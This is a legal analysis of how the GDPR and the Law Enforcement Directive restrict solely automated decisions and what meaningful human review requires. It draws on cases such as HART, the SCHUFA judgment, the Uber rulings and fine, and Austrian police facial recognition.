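# Human oversight of automated decisions under the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive: what a qualified reviewer can and cannot verify

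## The two laws and how an automated decision is made

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan, keeps an account or is stopped for questioning at an airport. European Union law restricts it in two places. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers companies and most public bodies. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers the police and other authorities that deal with crime. Both laws forbid a machine to make a decision with serious consequences on its own unless an exception applies, and both rely on a human to make such decisions acceptable.

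Restrictions on automated decisions are older than either law. France's data protection act of 1978 barred decisions that rested only on an automated profile of someone's personality. Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, the EU's general data protection law of 1995, set a similar rule for all member states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, traces Article 22 of the GDPR to these earlier rules (FPF, 2022). The 1995 directive did not cover police cooperation, which got its own version of the rule in 2008. That version applied only to data that member states passed to one another.

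Typically, software flags, scores or matches someone, and an official or employee then signs the decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a November 2026 article on the news site netzpolitik.org, mentions four Uber drivers who challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. A driver in that position needs to know whether anyone looked into the suspicion or merely passed it on.

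### From data to consequence

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) illustrates the steps in such a decision. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed the tool with researchers at the University of Cambridge and used it to forecast whether a person in custody would reoffend. The legal scholar Lynskey (2019), in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*, uses HART to test the scope of the two laws.

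The process starts with data. HART took in 34 facts about a suspect, of which 29 concerned past offending and the others were age, gender, two forms of home postcode and the number of police intelligence reports on the person. The model is the rule that turns such facts into a forecast, and Durham's was built from about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. The output is whatever the system gives to the person who has to act on it: a score, a match, a flag or a recommendation. HART's output was a risk class, and the consequence was that suspects in the moderate class could join a rehabilitation programme instead of taking the usual route. The custody officer still made the decision, using the forecast as an aid.

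Many systems produce a number instead of a class, so someone has to choose the threshold at which that number triggers an action. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 1,000 and refuses everyone below 600. The bank chooses 600 by weighing the bad loans it will tolerate against the good customers it is willing to turn away, because the data does not determine the threshold. HART's designers made a similar choice when they preferred "cautious" errors, which overstate a suspect's risk, to "dangerous" ones, which understate it. They first estimated the tool's accuracy at 68.5%, but a later check found 62.8%. The rate of the most dangerous errors held steady, so the additional errors overstated people's risk. An officer who reads "high risk" on a screen does not see the designers' preference or the results of these accuracy checks.

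People whom a system wrongly flags or matches are false positives. Their number depends on how often the software errs and on the base rate, which is the share of people in the whole group who have the trait the software looks for. For example, a benefits office might screen 100,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its software catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest claims, there are 999 false positives, and only about one flag in twelve is right. If 10,000 of the claims were fraudulent instead, the same software would catch 9,000 frauds and wrongly flag 900 honest people. About nine flags in ten would then be right, although a flag would look the same on the screen in both cases.

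Both laws define profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their work performance, finances, health, reliability, behaviour or movements. HART profiled people in this sense. Automated decisions don't always involve profiling, as when a speed camera automatically sends out fines, and a shop may profile its customers without making any important decisions about them. Articles 22 and 11 are about the decision, whether or not profiling contributed to it.

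Some models are simple enough to work through on paper, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. A model is opaque when the person relying on its output cannot trace how it was calculated from the input, because the calculation is too complicated or the supplier keeps it secret.

### Where a person can stand

A person can step in at two points in the chain. The first is between the output and the consequence, when a custody officer reads the forecast, or a loan officer reads the score, and decides what to do before anything happens to the suspect or the applicant. This is human involvement. If it is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, so neither Article 22 nor Article 11 applies. The second comes after the decision has taken effect, for example when a machine has lawfully refused a loan and the applicant asks for a person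 to look at the case again. This is human intervention on request, one of the safeguards that make the automated refusal lawful. The reviewer is the person who examines the output at either point.

The same employee could review a case before or after the decision, but the legal results are very different. Review after the decision is part of the protection that the two articles provide, while review before it takes the case outside them. The organisation then needs no exception and owes none of the articles' safeguards, though the rest of data protection law still applies. This gives organisations a good reason to have someone review cases before the decision. It is also partly why Lynskey thinks controllers can easily avoid the prohibition. She argues that if Durham's officers had simply left risky decisions to the tool, those decisions should have counted as automated, regardless of the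 paperwork.

In policing, a person usually reviews the software's output before a decision is made. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. If that is right, most people flagged by police software cannot invoke Article 11, and their protection depends on how well an officer reviewed the output.

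### Which law governs whom

Each law places its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for the decision. The LED applies when a "competent authority" processes personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, to carry out criminal penalties, or to guard against threats to public security. Competent authorities include police forces, prosecutors, and private bodies that national law entrusts with public powers for these purposes. The GDPR covers nearly all other processing of personal data.

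Which law applies depends as much on why data is processed as on who processes it. The GDPR covers a police force that uses software to sort job applications, because hiring is not law enforcement. It also covers a bank that keeps customer data because the law requires it to and gives some of that data to investigators. When the police send information to a social service for purposes unrelated to crime, the GDPR governs the transfer. Neither law covers national security. Lynskey points out that the distinction between national and public security is blurred, and protests and riots are an obvious source of disputes.

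Both laws can also apply to different stages of the same decision. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that HART's postcode data drew on a commercial product from Experian, a data broker. Experian's processing came under the GDPR, while the police's use of offending records came under the LED. Lynskey suggests that the broker's postcode profile might be open to challenge under Article 22, before any police officer had seen a forecast.

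### The two articles side by side

The table sets out the wording of Article 22 and recital 71 of the GDPR, and of Article 11 (*Automated individual decision-making*) and recital 38 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but are not binding on their own. The text of recital 71 comes from EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

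| | GDPR: Article 22 and recital 71 | LED: Article 11 and recital 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A right of the individual not to be subject to a solely automated decision | A prohibition that member states must enact |
| Trigger | Legal effects, or effects of similar significance | An adverse legal effect, or a significant effect |
| Exceptions | Necessity for a contract; authorisation by EU or national law; explicit consent | Authorisation by EU or national law |
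| Minimum safeguards in the article | Under contract or consent: human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a chance to contest. Under a law: "suitable measures" in that law | Human intervention |
| What the recital adds | Specific information and an explanation; no such decisions about children | Specific information; intervention "in particular" to give one's view, get an explanation or challenge the decision |
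| Sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |
| Discriminatory profiling | No separate ban; the recital calls on controllers to prevent discriminatory effects | Banned where it results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data |

The difference in form once looked important because, if Article 22 were only a right, a company could automate its decisions freely and change course only for the few people who objected. Lynskey takes this concern from the American scholar Margot Kaminski. EU regulators recommended treating Article 22 as a prohibition from the start, and the Court of Justice of the EU did so in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, so the two laws now have much the same effect on this point.

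Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples of decisions that trigger its rules: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. For police work, the best guide is the *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which national data protection authorities met until 2018. It gives closer surveillance or heavier security measures as typical adverse legal effects, and a passenger being unable to board because her name is on a blacklist as an example of a significant effect. Trivial effects do not count under either law. The word "adverse" narrows the LED a little, since a legal effect in the person's favour does not trigger Article 11, but the article also covers decisions that significantly affect the person, which includes most of what would matter to anyone.

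The LED is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it has one exception where the GDPR has three. It leaves out consent and contract. Consent given to the police is seldom free, since they can order people to comply, and recital 35 of the directive rules it out as a legal ground for processing. Contract is not relevant to an arrest. The remaining exception is controlled by the state whose police want to use the software, because a government can make solely automated policing decisions lawful by legislating for them. Under recital 33, the measure need not even be an act of parliament, provided that it is clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects and that national constitutional law does not demand more. The main limit on this exception is therefore the safeguards.

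Where a law authorises the decision, the directive is unexpectedly more specific than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive guarantees at least human intervention, while Article 22 of the GDPR lets the legislator choose the "suitable measures" and reserves its fixed list of safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent. Recital 71 of the GDPR would extend that list to every case, but recitals are not binding. Article 11 omits the chance to give one's view and to contest the decision. The Article 29 Working Party draws these safeguards from recital 38 of the directive and urges national legislators to enact them. Lynskey reads the omission more pessimistically, as a sign that the directive may not require them. Her reading is closer to the binding text, and under it a suspect has them only if his own country enacted them.

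To use the right to ask for a human reviewer, a person also has to know that the decision was automated. The GDPR requires controllers to disclose solely automated decisions, but the LED does not explicitly require this. The Working Party finds a partial substitute in the LED's general provision on further information, though member states may restrict that provision to protect investigations.

Sensitive data, which the laws call special categories, include data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data that identify a person. The LED's ban on discriminatory profiling has no exception, and in the Working Party's view no national law may create one, but proving a breach is harder. Ethnicity was not among HART's 34 inputs, but Big Brother Watch reported that the Experian profiles included a category called "Asian Heritage". Lynskey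 asks whether using such profiles in the tool was compatible with Article 11, since a postcode can indicate a trait that nobody entered.

### National law and pending changes

The GDPR applies directly throughout the EU. A directive requires member states to legislate, so a person who objects to a police decision will normally rely on the national law that implements Article 11. States had until 6 May 2018 to pass one, and they may go further than the directive. Britain went further before it left the EU. Under the rules the ICO describes, a person can obtain human intervention, give their view, get an explanation and challenge the decision. Elsewhere, whether national law complies with the directive is still in dispute. EDRi's *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, recommends aligning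 national law with the directive.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, along with other parts of the GDPR, in the Digital Omnibus package. A draft that circulated among member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the 2016 wording still applies as of December 2026.

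A later law, the AI Act of 2024, separately requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. However, legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Clubic, *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles*, 2026).

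## When a decision counts as solely automated

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit-scoring judgment usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice split the test in Article 22 into three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. An organisation that wants to avoid the prohibition can dispute any of them. The credit agency SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, while Uber argued that its decisions weren't solely automated.

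### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court reads the word more broadly than its ordinary sense of a final act, such as a letter refusing a loan. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the result of a calculation can be a decision. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) takes much the same view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch minister responsible for taxes. It treats every choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision. The authority argues that under a narrower definition, a computer could seriously affect people without making a "decision", and they would have no protection.

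In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company. SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. It calculates a score by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as the others did. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

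OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court considered the three conditions in turn. It held that the concept of a decision was wide enough to include a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. The Court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the decision. The credit agency is therefore responsible under Article 22.

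The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had scored her. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court considered the exception for decisions that national law authorises, but doubted that the German provision was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice added that any such law must provide at least the safeguards that Article 22 lists for decisions based on contract or consent, although the article's wording leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislator.

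Suppose a bank clerk signs every refusal that follows a low score. The Court did not examine the role of any bank employee, but its reasoning suggests that the signature would not make SCHUFA's score any less automated. If the bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score is itself a decision, and SCHUFA has made it before the clerk opens the file. The bank's refusal is a second decision, and whether it is also solely automated depends on what the clerk actually does.

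The judgment leaves it unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that refuses low scorers in "almost all cases" clearly relies on it enough, but a bank might refuse 70% of them and lend to the rest after an interview. The Court also did not distinguish between a clerk who approves every result unread and one who checks each file carefully but nearly always agrees because the scores are reliable, though both would produce about the same refusal rate. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, as noted in a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law. A credit agency that could show that lenders often depart from its scores would have a better case than SCHUFA had.

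National authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit indicators and an August 2026 Berlin judgment against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. The Court of Justice was interpreting the GDPR, but Article 11 of the LED uses the same phrase, "based solely on automated processing". If custody officers almost always followed a forecast like HART's, a suspect could argue that the forecast was the decision.

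### When human involvement is only a token

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines (WP251, revised in February 2018), a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. If "solely" were read literally, an employer could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm" on every rejection.

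A decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In an example from WP251, software produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it along with other factors before deciding. That decision is not solely automated, even if the person agrees with the software. Under the guidelines, controllers assessing a system's risks should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

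The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave much open. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025), a record of answers to questions from Dutch members of parliament, the government acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what makes human involvement meaningful. It is easier to say when involvement falls short, which happens if nobody looks at the case or if somebody does but has no real influence on it. Uber has faced findings of both kinds.

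### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted information about the algorithms that matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud (Metikoš 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. A driver whose case had involved meaningful human review would therefore have no such right.

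One of the three cases was about deactivated accounts. Uber had told the drivers that they had broken its terms by committing fraud, and they could no longer work through the app. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, mentions a significant loss of income and a lack of personal contact. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog that covered the first round of the litigation, Uber said an "Operational Risk team" decided whether to end a driver's access. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, reports that software first flagged possible fraud and two members of the team then dealt with the case.

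The appeal court found that the decisions were solely automated even though two employees reviewed each case. In the summary by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). To satisfy the test, a company therefore needs evidence that its review team could change the result and actually examined the cases, not just that it had a team and a procedure.

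The court granted most of the drivers' requests for information but refused one driver's. It accepted that Uber and Ola had trade secrets to protect, but not that these justified withholding everything. Metikoš welcomes the result but criticises the narrow reading of the right. He thinks people have just as much interest in an explanation when a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it, as is often the case. Austria's data protection authority had taken the wider view in 2020.

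### The fine of August 2026

The second finding against Uber began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026 for Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

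The authority objected to two practices. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to take unnecessary detours or accept trips they did not mean to complete. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) classes these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The decisions had a significant effect because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing from the platform. The authority also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about the automated decisions.

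Uber disputes much of this. In a Reuters report published by CNA, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denied automating any permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. The small number may be a reason for a smaller fine, but Article 22 protects each driver regardless of how many are affected.

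Uber also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension, but being able to dispute it after software has imposed it can't make it a human decision.

PPC Land reported in August that Uber had filed an appeal, so the fine is not final. It also reported that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped the practices.

The fine does not establish how good a human review must be, although it is likely to be cited often as proof that companies need a proper one. The authority found no human review at all, so it did not have to decide whether a two-minute check would have been enough, or whether the employee would have had to speak to the driver. The 2023 ruling is more useful on that point because the court had some human review to assess and found it symbolic. The appeal could still raise the question, because if Uber shows that employees took part in the permanent deactivations,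 the judges will have to consider what those employees contributed.

### Which effects are significant

A legal effect, such as losing a contract, a benefit or the right to enter a country, is usually easy to recognise. Effects of similar significance are harder to identify. WP251 gives decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university admission as examples. The decision must be able to considerably affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Most targeted advertising does not meet this standard, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial difficulty might.

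The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also concludes from the Amsterdam rulings that the test concerns what this type of decision can do to people, so even a decision in someone's favour can qualify under the GDPR. It further concludes from them that small effects can add up when the system repeatedly makes the same kind of decision about the same person.

A Dutch class action against Uber relies on this kind of accumulation. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the foundation's claim, alleges that automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides breaches Article 22. The pay for one ride hardly matters, but economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are provisional and come from the claimant, not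 a court. If the argument succeeds, Uber will find it hard to rely on human involvement, because nobody can review every ride offer before it reaches a driver.

### Software that picks whom to investigate

Tax offices and benefits agencies can't examine every file, so they often let software choose which ones an official should see. The software alone determines who comes under suspicion, although being chosen is not a penalty and a person looks at the case before anything else happens.

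The Dutch government asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens about this in April 2024, with income tax as the main example. The Dutch tax administration checks every return against a set of selection rules. One rule might pick out people who have just bought their first home, because they often make mistakes. If a rule applies, the system can send the return to an official, and if none applies, it issues the tax assessment itself.

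In its advice of October 2024, the authority treated both outcomes as decisions based on profiling. Software that labels 1% of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99%, as low risk. But the authority did not think selection for an ordinary check had a significant effect. It reasoned that the taxpayer's legal position stays the same, and that having to answer questions or wait longer for an assessment is not serious enough to count as significant.

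The authority concluded that an agency may use such software without specific legislation if it meets five conditions:

- It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The person faces consequences only after meaningful human involvement.
- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
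- The person can find out about the selection.

The third and fourth conditions are easy to fail. If the computer in effect determines whose home gets an inspection, and the official doesn't know how the selection rule works, the authority regards the visit as the result of a solely automated decision. The same can be true where an agency automatically passes a risk label to other agencies, or where being selected once leads to a full investigation every year. The authority expects the official at least to check whether the assumption behind the rule is true of the individual taxpayer, which in the example means checking whether the new homeowner made a mistake.

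Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice in a Dutch law journal in April 2025. According to the government's summary for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, she had two main objections. She found the five conditions hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision is based solely on profiling. She also argued that the authority had overlooked the right to respect for private life, under which the state needs a legal basis to interfere.

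The government replied that the mismatch was understandable, since the conditions are meant for selections that fall outside Article 22. This is only partly convincing. Only the third and fourth conditions keep a selection outside the article, while the others come from discrimination law and the duty to give reasons. Because the authority put them all in one list, it is difficult to tell which failure makes a selection a prohibited decision and which makes it unlawful for some other reason. On private life, the government agreed with Çapkurt that any interference needs a clear and foreseeable law, but thought the laws giving agencies their tasks could serve as one.

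A member of parliament also asked whether the advice contradicted *SCHUFA*. The government saw no contradiction, and the cases do differ, because a poor credit score nearly always led to a refusal, whereas an official examines a tax return selected for a check and may find nothing wrong. If officials almost always corrected the selected returns without examining them properly, this difference would disappear. An outsider cannot easily find out whether this happens. The government accepted that without transparency a citizen cannot establish what role the selection played, but it declined to publish a list of all the profiling algorithms in use.

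The advice is less useful to people whom the software never selects. Their tax assessments are solely automated decisions because they have legal effects and no official sees them. The authority still considers them lawful. Dutch law exempts public bodies from the prohibition when a decision is not based on profiling, and here the amount comes from the taxpayer's own return and other known facts. The profiling affected only whether an official would look at the assessment. General administrative law provides the safeguards by letting people object to an assessment.

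This works well for a taxpayer whose return is correct, but someone who forgot to claim a deduction pays too much because the system accepts her return. The authority wants agencies to detect mistakes that harm the citizen as well as those that harm the state. That would require more software, and until it exists she has to notice the mistake herself, because officials who see only the selected returns won't.

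WP251 describes an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and uses software to draw up a shortlist. Even if recruiters carefully interview everyone on the list, no person reviews the applicants the software rejected. Rejection is the serious outcome in recruitment, and for these applicants the decision was solely automated, so the employer needs an exception and must offer the safeguards that come with it. The guidelines accept that such a filter may be necessary for entering into a contract when there are too many applications to read.

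### Why complying with the AI Act is not enough

A company's decisions can still be solely automated after it has arranged human oversight under the AI Act. The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them, and it requires the organisations that use these systems to assign competent people to the task. A supervisor may be able to disregard an output or stop the system without ever looking at most individual cases. For example, a recruitment system with a well-trained supervisor could reject 10,000 applicants without anyone opening their files.

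Under Article 22, the decision about this applicant is solely automated if no one had a real influence on it before it took effect. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so the company has to comply with both. Oversight under the Act can help if the supervisor examines individual cases and changes some of the results, because her work on those cases takes the decisions outside Article 22.

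Article 22 also covers more systems than the Act's oversight duties do, because it applies to any automated processing, however simple. PPC Land notes in its report on the Uber fine that it makes no difference whether a system is labelled artificial intelligence. A rule simple enough for a spreadsheet, such as deactivating every driver whose average rating falls below a fixed number, could still breach Article 22.

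## The right to a human after the machine has decided

A bank can lawfully let software refuse loans on its own if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Where the exception is contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the applicant the right to obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Someone at the bank must then reconsider the refusal, hear her side and be able to reverse it.

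The reviewer will usually work for the organisation whose software made the decision, because the right to human review does not include a right to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer upholds the decision, the person affected can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

### What changes when the review comes later

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. An employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result, and the regulator still treats the decision as solely automated. Spot checks don't change this, since some decisions would still be issued without review.

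When the review comes after the decision, the person has to live with the decision until the review is finished. The GDPR gives the controller a month to respond to a request, with two more if the request is complex, and Article 22 does not suspend the decision during that time. A driver whose account a platform has blocked can lose a month's income even if the reviewer then decides in his favour. British police forces had a similar timetable under the rules that applied until 2026. According to the ICO, a person had one month to ask for a review, orally or in writing, and the force had one month to reply with the outcome and the steps it had taken.

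Review before a decision and review after it also cover different cases. An organisation that wants to keep all its decisions outside Article 22 must have a reviewer consider every one, whereas review after an automated decision covers only the people who ask for it. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year and the bank can spare 1,000 hours of staff time to review them. Employees would have six minutes per case if they checked every refusal before it went out, but an hour per case if they reviewed refusals only on request and 1,000 people asked.

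The later reviewer also has the person's own account of the facts, which may be the only evidence that the data is wrong. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has documented the case of Jason, who was looking for social housing. Software excluded him from viewings because it had miscalculated his income. Jason knew what he earned, but an employee who saw only the calculated figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

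If the error that excluded Jason affected everyone with irregular pay, reversing his exclusion would leave the others excluded until they complained too or someone corrected the calculation. Requests for review also give the organisation a skewed picture of its software, because people rarely contest errors in their favour.

### Who asks for a review

In April 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published a survey that the research firm Invior had conducted a year earlier, in which 1,480 members of an online panel took part. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* reports that 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention. The headline is wrong about this right, since most respondents said they knew of it. But it was much less well known than the right to find out what an organisation does with one's data (89%) or the right to have data corrected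 or deleted (81%).

Real awareness is probably lower than the survey suggests. Only 15% of the people Invior invited completed the questionnaire, and those who did may take more interest in the subject than most. The list of rights included an invented one, a right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it existed, so some of those who recognised the real right may have been guessing too. Focus group participants thought the real right was important but had not realised they could use it.

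To use the right, a person who knows about it must also suspect that software was involved. Survey respondents rated how likely it was that algorithms had caused several situations. When advertisements for party supplies followed someone around the internet, 87% thought algorithms were a probable cause. Only 39% thought so when large companies kept rejecting a job applicant, and 36% when a housing applicant never got a viewing. The housing scenario was taken from the case of Jason, who found out that software was involved only because he asked to see his data. Respondents were least likely to suspect software in the situations where a human review would have mattered most.

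In the same survey, about one in five respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% had complained to the organisation, 5% had contacted the authority and 39% had not complained. The most common reasons for not complaining were not knowing they could (31%) and not knowing where or how (27%). The question was about unexplained decisions, so people may have made some of them, although PPC Land describes them as automated.

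These figures give a rough idea of how many errors a review on request would miss. If the 1,000 people whom the bank wrongly refused asked for a review as often as the respondents complained, 440 of them would ask. The other 560 errors would remain even if the reviewer never made a mistake. Employees who spent six minutes on each of the 10,000 refusals would do better than that reviewer if they caught more than 44% of the errors. The real share of people who ask could well be lower, because the respondents knew that something had gone unexplained, whereas a refused borrower may assume that the bank was right.

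An organisation can improve these numbers by telling people, in the refusal itself, that software made the decision and how to get a person to review it. This would most help people who don't know they can complain, and would do less for the 18% of non-complainers who saw no point in complaining.

### Police decisions need safeguards in the law itself

Article 11 of the LED permits a solely automated decision only under a law "which provides appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of the data subject", including at least human intervention. A statute that authorises automated police decisions without providing for human review therefore does not satisfy Article 11. Going by the wording, a police force could not make up for the omission by promising to review complaints or by issuing an internal instruction to its officers.

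Austria's data protection authority took this approach to safeguards in a facial recognition decision of 22 July 2026, although it applied a different article. The Austrian legal database JUSLINE (2026) has the text. In March 2023 the Vienna police arrested a man at a demonstration against a gas industry conference, on suspicion of resisting officers and taking part in group violence. He did not identify himself, so they photographed his face. On 5 April, officers used software to compare the photo with a central police database. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works, which represented him, says the database holds more than 600,000 faces. A picture of him came first in the results, with a score of 91.15%. The police then treated him as a suspect and questioned him in June. Prosecutors dropped the case in February 2024.

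The police relied on a section of the Austrian Security Police Act that allows them to process the data in this database. They argued that the section set conditions for using the data and that they had taken their own procedural and organisational measures. The authority rejected both arguments. It held that the section was a general authorisation with no specific safeguards for automated face matching. It also held that safeguards had to exist primarily in legislation, so the police could not substitute their own measures, which they had not described. The authority agreed that the police could not have identified the man by less intrusive means, but this was only one of the conditions for using biometric data.

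The police also cited a bill's explanatory notes, which mentioned automated comparison of photos. The authority replied that explanatory notes are not law. It added that parliament had replaced the draft's phrase "use and compare" with the vaguer "process", which made it harder to argue that parliament had knowingly approved such comparison.

According to epicenter.works, the authority accepted its argument that Article 11 of the LED requires a law with safeguards, including the right to human intervention. But the decision rests on the Austrian provision that implements Article 10, the LED's rule on sensitive data, and does not mention human intervention. The authority's examples of possible safeguards include limiting searches to certain offences, requiring approval from a court or another independent body, and restricting staff access.

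The reasoning should still apply to Article 11, whose wording is if anything clearer. Article 10 makes the processing of sensitive data "subject to appropriate safeguards", which leaves some room to argue about who must provide them, while Article 11 requires the authorising law to provide them. A court that accepted the authority's reading of Article 10 would find it hard to let the police supply their own safeguards under Article 11.

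The authority did not have to decide whether the match was a solely automated decision. Officers started the search and received a ranked list, and the authority's decision does not describe how they checked the first result before treating the man as a suspect. If an officer made a real assessment, Article 11 would not apply, but Article 10 still would, because it covers biometric identification whether or not a person checks the match. Article 10 is therefore the safer argument for someone in his position, since he doesn't have to prove whether or how an officer checked the match.

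A right to human intervention would have done little for this man. The software had found the right person, so a reviewer who compared the two photos would have confirmed the match. He also learned of the search only in April 2024, after asking the police for his data and two months after the investigation ended. A limit on the offences for which police may run such searches, or a requirement to ask a court first, could have protected him without any action on his part.

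In another Austrian case, the identification was wrong. Prosecutors in Graz had an arrest warrant issued for a man they believed to be the leader of a counterfeiting gang, and he spent about two months in custody in Serbia. Krone's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig* traces the suspicion to video from a supermarket camera, and epicenter.works blames facial recognition software. A second look at the images could have helped him only before the arrest, when he did not know he needed to ask for one.

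A court may overturn the decision on the Vienna search. Krone reported in July that Austria's interior ministry had called the decision incomprehensible and announced that it would challenge it in the Federal Administrative Court. Until a higher court rules, the decision remains a regulator's view of one country's police law.

### Britain replaces the ban with permission

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the old article, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision alone. Now it can rely on most of the ordinary grounds for processing data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person.

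Two restrictions remain. The organisation cannot rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved purposes for which organisations don't have to weigh the effect on individuals. If the decision uses sensitive data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law.

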